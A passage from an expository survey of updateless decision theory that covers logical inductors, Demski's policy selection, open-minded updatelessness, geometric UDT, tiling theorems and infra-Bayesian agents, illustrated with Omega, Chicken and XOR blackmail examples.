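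1. The trader is rich enough to set both conditional expectations, so the agent expects 5 from one act and 0 from the other.
2. The agent takes the $5.
3. The bet about the $5 was accurate, and the bet about the $10 is void, so the trader loses nothing.
4. The next day, the trader has just as much money and does the same again.

A rival that bets correctly on the $10 can't profit either, because its bets are void too. The market therefore meets the no-exploitation criterion even though it is wrong about the $10 forever. (This assumes that the prover confirms each act and payoff before the next round. If it is slower, the trader can do the same on a sparser series of days.)

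One commenter proposes funding other traders so that the price of each act never falls below some minimum. Another replies that the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that. A third points out that the payoffs in this example are easy to prove, so an inductor that immediately believed whatever had been proved would get it right. But inductors are meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its acts lead to.

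Acting at random occasionally would solve this example, because the rich trader would lose its bets about the $10 whenever the agent took it. But an agent that makes many decisions may eventually do something disastrous at random.

Random acts also mislead an agent when its payoff depends on a prediction, as they did for the would-be security guard. Suppose the agent gets the amount it takes plus $100 times that day's market probability that it takes the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets about $105, and one that reliably takes the $10 gets about $10. However, the market has no information about when the agent will act at random, so its prediction is the same whichever act the agent tries. Taking the $10 always seems to bring $5 more, so the agent learns to take it and ends up with about $10. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it, such an agent learns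 to defect for the same reason, and the opponent then learns to expect defection.

### No prior to return to

The second obstacle is that an inductor can't be updateless about computations. Suppose a powerful predictor knows everything about an agent except one random bit, which the agent knows. The agent again takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

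The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which is worth

0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50.

An agent that uses a logical inductor instead learns to take the $10 whether the bit is 0 or 1, so it gets $10. When the bit is 1, its act can't change what it would have done if the bit had been 0, and when the bit is 0, there is no prize to win. Acting randomly doesn't help, even though this predictor can foresee random acts. Alice's card game, in which she has to hide low cards to be able to hide high ones, has the same structure.

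A UDT agent would solve this problem by going back to its prior, in which each value of the bit has probability one half. A Bayesian agent can do this because all of its later beliefs come from its prior by conditioning. A logical inductor's later prices instead depend on which traders have made money. Its earliest prices can be almost anything, so an agent that went all the way back to them would have no sound basis for choosing its policy.

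### Going back part of the way

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) has the agent go back only part of the way. An agent that will eventually run its inductor for *n* days first runs it for a much shorter time, *f*(*n*), and uses the early prices to choose a policy for using the later ones. Demski's example of *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of *n*. With base-2 logarithms, an agent that will run its inductor for a million days chooses its policy after about 20 days.

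1. The agent lists some programs. Each takes the prices on day *n* as its input and returns an act.
2. For each program, the agent uses the prices on day *f*(*n*) to estimate its expected utility, conditional on choosing that program. It picks the program with the highest estimate.
3. It runs the inductor up to day *n* and gives the prices to the chosen program.
4. It does whatever the program returns.

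Leaving out some details, this is

*p*\* = argmax over *p* of E_*f*(*n*)(*U* | policy = *p*), and then *A*(*n*) = *p*\*(*P_n*).

Here *p* is a program, E_*f*(*n*) is an expectation based on the early prices, *P_n* is the set of later prices, and *A*(*n*) is the act. One program on the list might take whichever act looks best on day *n*, as an ordinary agent would. Another might pay Omega regardless of the later prices.

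The agent occasionally picks a program at random, so it learns what the other programs lead to and gets the five-and-ten problem right. The list also has to grow slowly as *n* increases. Otherwise, the agent would have poor estimates for most of the programs, and the one with the highest estimate would probably be overrated.

The agent never has to suppose something it knows to be false, because on day *f*(*n*) it doesn't yet know which program it will choose or what a predictor will do. It can therefore use ordinary conditional probabilities to link the two. In the closing sections of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski concludes that there may be no single correct account of what would happen if an agent chose differently. A decision problem looks different at each level of processing power, and Demski treats none of these views as the correct one, though some have most of the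 features people want from a counterfactual.

Paul Christiano comments that policy selection seems very close to Dai's unfinished UDT 2, which also chooses a program to become. Demski agrees that the two should solve the same problems, but notes that policy selection has a precise definition. It is only "mostly updateless", and *f* determines how updateless it is.

### Three problems that need different delays

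**The logical coin.** An agent using policy selection pays Omega the $100 if the digit of pi is too hard to compute by day *f*(*n*), because the inductor on that day assigns a probability of about one half to an odd digit, which would win the $1,000. By day *n*, the inductor may have determined that the digit is even, but the chosen program still pays.

The early inductor can know something about the digit without spoiling the bargain. If it gives odd a probability of *p*, a policy of paying is worth

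$1,000 × *p* − $100 × (1 − *p*) = $1,100 × *p* − $100,

so the agent pays as long as *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the early inductor has already computed the digit, the agent refuses. A slower-growing *f* would make it pay for easier digits too, but it would take longer to start choosing sensibly. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays over easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

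In the proof-based versions of the Newcomb problem **Agent Simulates Predictor**, one side had more computing time and the other had stronger axioms. With inductors, only time matters, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger axioms. The agent runs its inductor for *n* days, and the predictor runs one for fewer days, *g*(*n*).

An agent using policy selection takes one box if *f*(*n*) is sufficiently small compared with *g*(*n*). The predictor can then follow the calculation that selects the policy and respond to the result. If *n* is a million and *g*(*n*) is a thousand, an *f*(*n*) of 20 days might be early enough. If *f*(*n*) were larger than *g*(*n*), the early inductor could work out what was in the box before the agent chose a policy, and the agent would take both boxes.

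The best policy also depends on how the predictor fills the box. If she fills it whenever she is at least 95% sure the agent will take one box, the agent should take one box just over 95% of the time. It then gets the million plus, on average, almost $50. If she puts in an amount proportional to her confidence, the agent should always take one box.

In **XOR blackmail**, a reliable predictor knows whether a disaster is about to strike the agent. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the agent $1,000,000.

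An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. If it pays, it can infer that there is no disaster, and if it refuses, it can infer that there is one. But paying doesn't make the disaster any less likely. An agent that pays gets the letter in the 99% of cases without a disaster, so on average it loses

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

An agent that refuses gets the letter only when the disaster is coming, and loses $10,000 on average.

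An agent using policy selection will refuse to pay only if it chooses its policy before its inductor has taken in the letter. The early inductor can then learn that a policy of paying affects when letters arrive but not how likely the disaster is. In Demski's model, the predictor finds out how the agent would respond by running a copy of it that has received the letter, whether or not she sends the real one.

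### Why it still doesn't cross the bridge

In Demski's Troll Bridge for inductors, a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses only because it picked its policy at random. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 5 for staying put and 0 for being blown up. An agent that starts out expecting to be blown up will cross only when it picks its policy at random, so the troll will blow up the bridge every time and the agent will never learn that it could cross safely.

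An agent that starts out confident ends up refusing too. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that the early inductor has a proof of C by day *f*(*n*).
2. If *n* is large enough, the early inductor's expectations fit what it has proved, so the agent expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying put.
3. It therefore chooses a policy of staying put, and can cross only by picking a policy at random.
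4. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The early inductor eventually finds this proof, and from then on the agent doesn't cross the bridge except when it acts at random. Choosing a slower-growing *f* only delays this, because one general argument covers every bridge from some point on, and any *f* that keeps growing eventually gives the inductor time to find it. Omega's dig, by contrast, can get harder as *n* grows, so the early inductor may never catch up.

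Demski only sketched this proof, and credited most of the ideas to Sam Eisenstat. Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money wanted to cross. Demski replied that such a trader would lose its money at once if the inductor became certain of each theorem as soon as it was proved. If the inductor instead came to believe theorems quickly but not immediately, the argument might fail at step 2.

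### Choosing *f*

The early inductor has to know some logical facts and be ignorant of others.

| Problem | What it must know by day *f*(*n*) | What it must not know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Logical coin | Omega's prize depends on the agent's policy | The digit |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | The forecast depends on the agent's policy | The forecast |
| XOR blackmail | The policy affects the letter but not the disaster | That the letter has arrived |

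Suppose an inductor needs 30 days to learn how Omega's prize works and can compute the digit on day 50. An *f*(*n*) of 40 works, but 20 is too early and 60 is too late. If the inductor could compute the digit on day 10, no *f*(*n*) would work. Now suppose the same agent also faces a weak predictor, and its inductor needs 200 days to learn that the forecast depends on the agent's policy. No single *f*(*n*) suits both problems, because the first requires a value below 50 and the second requires at least 200.

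The theorems don't help a designer choose, because they describe only what happens eventually. The logarithm of *n* and the logarithm of that logarithm both grow slowly. For an agent that will run its inductor for a million days, the first is about 20 days and the second about 4. Both may lead to the right policy for large enough *n*, but a designer can't infer from this whether to trust the prices on day 4, day 20 or neither.

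Sometimes the agent would have to choose before it knew very basic things, such as whether it exists. Suppose an agent's creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers, and the agent dislikes planting them but would rather do so than never exist. An agent that knows it exists has no reason to plant them. An agent that uses policy selection plants them only if the early inductor leaves open whether the agent exists, which is impossible if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent or with data from the agent's senses.

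Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, suggests looking for problems like Omega's at the start and committing as soon as one turns up. Demski replies that an inductor's earliest beliefs are too poor to recognise such problems. Richard Ngo suggests adding a level. The agent would run its inductor for *f*(*f*(*n*)) days to decide how to use the prices on day *f*(*n*), then use those prices to decide how to use the prices on day *n*. Martín Soto answers that more levels give more protection against harmful facts but leave the first choice to an even more naive inductor.

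Two agents that use policy selection may also have different *f*s. Demski expected this to change their game dramatically, but hadn't worked out how. In Chicken, it would presumably restart the commitment race, since each designer would want their agent to settle its policy first.

Policy selection handles more problems than any rival method Demski knew of in 2017, but Demski calls it "just a dirty trick" for two reasons. Somebody has to choose *f* well, which takes much of the understanding that a theory of logical updatelessness was supposed to provide. The agent is also locked into the policy it chooses. That policy may be clever enough to copy better policies it discovers later, but nothing ensures this.

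### An inductor that sees no theorems

Garrabrant had hoped that a universal inductor would be a cleaner starting point. It is a logical inductor with a theorem prover that never proves anything, so the agent adds theorems only by conditioning on them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor conditioned on new axioms behaves like one that had those axioms from the start. A universal inductor looks like the prior that ordinary inductors lack. An agent could choose its policy before conditioning on any mathematics, so it would not have to choose *f*.

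*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, discusses what such an agent would do about a logical coin, in this case a distant binary digit of a mathematical constant. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid on 0. The agent has seen only the constant's early digits, and has a universal inductor that has run to its limit.

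The agent can learn the digit without seeing any theorems, because some traders are programs that compute the constant, and the early digits are enough to show that these traders are right. Suppose the agent is therefore 99% sure of the true digit. If that digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97, so the agent adopts it. If the digit is 0, the same policy is worth 0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.97, so the agent refuses. The agent is therefore willing to pay only when the digit is 1, in which case it is never asked to, and it still collects the prize if Omega believes it would have paid.

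The agent gets the best possible result, but it isn't updateless, because it knows the digit and adopts whichever policy suits it. To stop this, Omega would have to work out what the agent would do if the agent's own calculations gave the wrong digit. The traders compute the constant in every way a fast program can, including encrypted methods and methods nobody has invented yet. Omega would have to falsify all these computations, along with the mathematics they rely on.

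If Omega changed only the calculations it recognised, it would reward agents whose traders hid their work, just as it rewarded the agent that computed the digit twice. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, and that logical updatelessness is about controlling what a predictor computes. It also generalises the quick-hint case, arguing that before an agent chooses its policy, it should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed. The proof uses ordinary probability, though, so it doesn't strictly apply to inductors.

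The argument is a good reason to stop using universal inductors to represent logical ignorance, since withholding theorems from an inductor doesn't keep it ignorant of mathematics. It is a weaker objection to policy selection, which relies on the early inductor not having had time to compute the digit. It also doesn't apply to the version in which Omega commits on Monday, before anyone can compute the digit.

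### What to update on

Soto and Demski later tried to combine the benefits of learning and commitment in a framework where an agent gradually learns logic through an inductor. In 2024, Soto reported that the work had instead made the trade-off between the two look more fundamental. The framework left open exactly what the agent should update on.

In a comment beneath Demski's post on policy selection, Soto explains why no general method can set this parameter. An early inductor has updated on too little to have good beliefs, yet it has already updated on some harmful facts. To stop at the right point, an agent would have to know which facts were harmful. It could learn this by thinking for a long time, but by then it would have updated on them. Otherwise, it would have to be lucky enough to start with the right prior.

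The parameter also has more settings than *f* allows. One agent might update on digits of pi but not on facts about its opponents, while another does the opposite, and neither is more updateless. Policy selection sets only a stopping time, so the agent updates on whatever its inductor learns before then.

Soto's argument isn't a theorem, and some choice of *f* may still work well for the problems agents actually meet. Soto and Demski both look to human judgement for guidance on which facts to be updateless about. According to Demski, an AI that updates on too little could give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that updates on too much could miss out on cooperating with distant agents that reason as it does.

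## Can an agent keep learning and keep the benefits of being updateless?

An updateless agent that starts with a bad prior keeps acting on it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) illustrate this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* with a game of Chicken. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and then does what is best for himself. She loses nothing if she goes straight and he swerves, 1 if she swerves while he goes straight, and 10 if they crash. Her best policy is to always go straight, because he will foresee it and swerve.

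But Alice has never considered that some drivers are reckless and go straight whatever her policy is. If 30% of drivers are reckless, her policy costs her 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, while swerving for anyone who goes straight would cost only 1. If she had thought of reckless drivers but put them at 5%, she would have expected going straight to cost only 0.5, so she would still have gone straight and lost 3 on average.

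### What an agent can learn with a fixed prior

Updateless agents do respond to some evidence, as the one drawing balls from an urn did. Demski and colleagues show when this happens with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice flips before the real one. Let *h* be the probability of heads given those flips. If Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing the same flips, a policy of paying is worth

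$1,000 × (1 − *h*) − $100 × *h*,

which is positive when *h* is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row, *h* is 9/10 and the agent pays. After ten in a row, *h* is 11/12 and it refuses. If Omega instead averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent pays whatever it saw. It acts as if it had updated on the flips only when Omega also takes them as given.

The trouble comes from strange worlds in the prior. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines an agent that initially gives a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent therefore refuses Omega on Earth, and nothing it sees on Earth will change its mind. The lizards are much like No-mega, but Demski's point is about learning. An agent needs a broad prior to find out which world it is in, and a broad prior will contain worlds like Lizard World.

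A commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian could be just as stuck if it began with a strong belief in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can lower the Bayesian's probability for such a god, whereas the updateless agent keeps using the probability it started with. Another commenter suggested that lizards who reward updating might cancel out those who punish it. Demski conceded overstating the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel.

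### Revising the prior without updating on evidence

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* proposes a remedy that lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. An open-minded agent revises its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed or finds a better principle for setting priors. It works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it now understands, and follows the best policy under that prior among those consistent with its past actions. It does not revise its prior on ordinary evidence, such as how a coin landed. A closed-minded agent ignores new possibilities as well and keeps its original plan.

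This agent still pays Omega after an ordinary coin toss. It always knew the coin could land either way, so seeing heads adds no new possibility to its prior, and each side keeps a probability of one half. If it had never heard of Omega, it first adds Omega to its prior and then pays, unless it also adds No-mega with a high enough probability. This will not further persuade someone who sees no reason to honour a bargain that their past self never considered.

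Alice does better by being open-minded. When a driver goes straight at her, she realises that some drivers may be reckless. Suppose she decides that she should have given each kind of driver a probability of one half. Always going straight would then lose her 5 on average, so she swerves. She uses the probability she should have started with, and doesn't count seeing this driver go straight as further evidence that he is reckless.

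An ordinary driver can exploit this by going straight, knowing that this will make Alice think of reckless drivers and swerve. She loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing to him. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation and also follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They define a second version that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent, but they prefer the first. That seems right here, since the second version would lose 5 on average to avoid losing 1.

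They leave open how an agent should choose its revised prior. One popular rule is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities. Under this rule, someone who thought rain twice as likely as snow should still think so after hail occurs to them. But discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. An open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded, which would restart the commitment race. Opponents can predict a fixed policy more easily, so it is a more effective commitment.

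### Facing facts eventually

Demski goes further and considers letting an agent act on ordinary evidence too, after a delay. Under a condition called Eventual Learning, the agent uses beliefs that lag behind its observations but keep advancing without limit. For example, it might choose its policy in week 100 using what it had learned by week 50.

Suppose Omega comes every week and always refers to the same coin, which landed heads in the first week. A standard updateless agent pays $100 a week forever. The lagging agent pays until it updates on the toss, then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the latest toss is always too recent for the lagging agent to have updated on, so it keeps paying. Demski wants an agent that behaves this way in both cases, but doesn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. A stricter condition, Learning-UDT, would require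 the agent's choices to eventually agree with both its original prior and each updated version of it. Nobody knows whether a prior broad enough for learning can meet this condition.

Demski also sketches a justification for paying only some of the time. Suppose Omega visits five times over the same coin flip, the agent starts with $500, and each prize is $10,000. Demski treats the coin's two possible outcomes as two parties who bargain over the policy by maximising the product of their final wealth.

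| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the coin favours it | Wealth if it doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best compromise is to pay twice. An agent that maximised its average wealth would pay all five times and risk ending up with nothing.

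### Geometric UDT

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turns this sketch into a definite rule, meant to let an updateless AI learn what people value. Suppose the AI's designers think that people value either puppies or rainbows, with probability 0.5 each, and that the AI will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. Making whatever people turn out to want has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. So far, then, an updateless AI will learn what people value, because the policy of learning has the higher expected value.

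Now suppose that people who value puppies would also value puppies in the world where everyone prefers rainbows, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making what people want is still worth 95. An updateless AI therefore fills the world with rainbows even when it is certain that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI follows a fallback policy, π₀, which is whatever an agent that updates would do. Let *V_h*(π) be the value of a policy π if hypothesis *h* is true. The AI chooses the π that maximises

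the product, over all hypotheses *h*, of [*V_h*(π) − *V_h*(π₀)].

It has to consider only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback. Otherwise, as a commenter noted, two losses could multiply to give a large positive number.

In the example, any change that adds puppies removes rainbows, so no deal helps both sides and the AI makes whatever people want. If each world were ten times better suited to making what the other world's people wanted, the policy would include a trade between the two hypotheses, like the one between the agents that valued time and space. The result is always a policy that ordinary UDT would choose under some prior. In the original example, this "fair" prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19 (about 53%), compared with one half under the "honest" prior. At 10/19, making puppies and making rainbows are equally good.

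Another commenter thought the agent should always make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make and neither set of values depends on which world is real. Demski agreed that this follows if people's values really are half puppies and half rainbows. If people instead have one definite set of values that they can't yet state, geometric UDT is guaranteed to satisfy those values at least as well as updating would.

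The rule fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Neither can gain without the other losing, so the product is zero for every acceptable policy, and the AI has no reason to choose even a change that helps all the other hypotheses and harms neither of these two. Demski admits this and suggests that the rule might only need to satisfy a large enough coalition of hypotheses.

### Do these proposals escape the trade-off?

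Soto believes that open-minded updatelessness does not remove the trade-off between learning and commitment, and is only a way to explore which partial commitments look good given what we now know. A critic of Demski's defence similarly argues that no agent can tell in general which updates are safe, because someone could punish it for any of them, including an update about which prior it endorses.

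Demski answers that an agent can accept some of Omega's offers and refuse others, which captures part of the benefit of each approach. The critic replies that this doesn't help with any single offer, which the agent must accept or refuse. Both are right. With the usual $1,000 prize, the lagging agent loses $450 on average, by its original prior, each week it refuses. It accepts this loss because it no longer fully trusts that prior.

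Demski distrusts it because people don't know exactly which prior they endorse. If designers had narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, and one would lead to catastrophe, they would want their AI to find out which was correct and act on the answer. This is a good reason to let an agent change its prior, but it doesn't settle which changes to allow.

Geometric UDT leaves a similar choice to the designer, who has to decide how to divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails belong to the same hypothesis, the agent pays Omega, because paying gains $450 on average. If they are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because under the heads hypothesis paying is only a loss. Putting every world into one hypothesis gives ordinary UDT, and making each world its own hypothesis comes close to full updating. Other divisions fall between the two.

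Defenders of the open-minded approach reply that an agent can keep its old policy if it knows of a specific danger in revising its prior, and that otherwise it has no reason to expect one. This is sensible advice, but it can't protect an agent from a trick it hasn't thought of.

### Would the agent keep its own decision theory?

Critics of updating also argue that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. In 2024, Demski could answer that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would choose not to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues have since proved this under certain assumptions.

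A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time, even when it can alter itself. An earlier version of the agent then trusts the later ones, in the sense that it wouldn't prefer to modify them. The same question of trust arises when a person decides whether to rely on an AI. We can learn little about such trust from the theorems for UDT 1.1 and for a UDT 1.0 agent that never fails to coordinate with itself.

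A second theorem for UDT 1.0 comes closer to describing real trust. Suppose a robot could rewire itself so that it will do *b* when it later sees a red light. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The rewiring changes only one response and can't force further rewiring.
- Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then doing *b* anyway.
- The robot expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best option it can identify now.
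- The later act that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with what the robot does now.
- The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, though it needn't know what it will do.

By the second assumption, the robot can compare rewiring with pretending to rewire and then doing *b*. Pretending and then doing *b* can't be better than the best combination of an act now and an act later. By the remaining assumptions, the robot expects to do at least as well as that best combination if it leaves itself alone. It therefore never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

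The third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to do without it by allowing errors that average out as the agent learns.

The second assumption is also doubtful if a decision matters partly because of what it correlates with. A commenter on Demski's defence compares a person deciding whether to program an AI to do something with the AI itself deciding, a thousand years later, whether to do it. The person's decision presumably correlates with other people's decisions, and the AI's with those of other superintelligences, so the person may have reason to fix the AI's choice in advance. Demski accepts that ruling this out requires a big assumption, but expects any such theorem to need one.

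None of these theorems covers an agent that revises its prior. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description, Demski reports only a limited result for agents based on logical induction and hopes to improve on it with the open-minded approach.

### Preparing for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian agents, like the ones that haggled in Chicken, deal with a doubtful prior by relying on it less. Where the agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possible environments, *H*, and judges each policy by the worst of them:

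π\* = argmax over π of min over *e* in *H* of E(*U* | π, *e*).

An environment *e* can depend on the agent's policy, as it does when there is a predictor. The agent still uses ordinary probabilities wherever it can assign them.

After an observation, the agent carries forward, as a fixed sum, the value of the possibilities it has ruled out, so that its later choices match its earlier plan. With Omega's coin, an agent that sees heads still counts 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 for the prize under a policy of paying. Subtracting 0.5 × $100 for the payment leaves $450, so it pays.

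This rule still requires choosing which possibilities to consider. If *H* contains one environment with Omega and another with No-mega, an agent that would pay gets nothing from No-mega, and an agent that would refuse gets nothing from Omega. Both policies have a worst case of zero, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy *a*, between 50% and 100%, responded to that policy. Always taking one box is worth 10*a* and always taking both is worth 10(1 − *a*) + 1, so one-boxing is better when *a* is above 0.55. Over 1,000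 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of this threshold.

This confirms that the program can handle environments that depend on its policy, but it is a weak test of learning and of worst-case reasoning. The agent already knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An EDT agent would also take one box against an accurate predictor.

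Another experiment tested the worst-case rule. An agent repeatedly chose between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that they were in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not. Regret is how much less an agent can expect to earn than it would by following the best policy for its world.

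| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with an accurate prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. So far, their agent handles only small problems in which each decision is independent of the others.

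### Many contracts instead of one policy

Nesov doubts that an agent should look for one policy to cover everything. He suggests that possible agents, including versions of one agent that know different things, could make many smaller contracts with one another. Each agent would act on the contracts that apply to its situation. An agent could be updateless about a fact without forgetting it, by letting a version of itself that doesn't know the fact make certain decisions.

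An agent that knows a digit of pi could therefore use it on a quiz show and still pay Omega under a contract with a version of itself that doesn't know the digit. It could also make new contracts as it learned. A commenter on Demski's defence similarly proposes many local commitments that keep coordinating with each other, and thinks any commitment that can't do this is a bad one.

This is an attractive picture of how learning and commitment might coexist, but it lacks a rule for choosing contracts. An agent could imagine a counterpart for almost any bargain, including one with the lizards. Nesov recognises that the agent has to pick whom to trade with, and this choice seems at least as hard as choosing a prior.

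### Updating on everything

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann thinks agents should update fully and stop appealing to counterfactual selves. An agent who does this refuses to pay Omega after seeing heads. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) models an agent who sees herself as both a decision-maker and part of the natural world. As Demski understands Herrmann's view, UDT and EDT don't really conflict, because UDT is about which policy is best and EDT is about which act is best now.

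Demski objects that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so its decisions shouldn't work against each other. But Demski allows that an agent might care specifically about how things go in the real world, whichever way the coin landed. Such an agent could refuse to pay without its decisions working against each other.

Full updating also has a practical advantage in Alice's game, because she can do it without knowing what share of drivers are reckless. If she updated on everything, she would swerve whenever she saw a driver going straight. Ordinary drivers would take advantage of this, so she would lose 1 in every game. If she always went straight, she would lose on average 10 times the share of drivers who are reckless, so updating is better once that share is above 10%. Whatever the share is, by updating she loses on average at most 1 more per game than she would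 with the best policy for someone who knows it.
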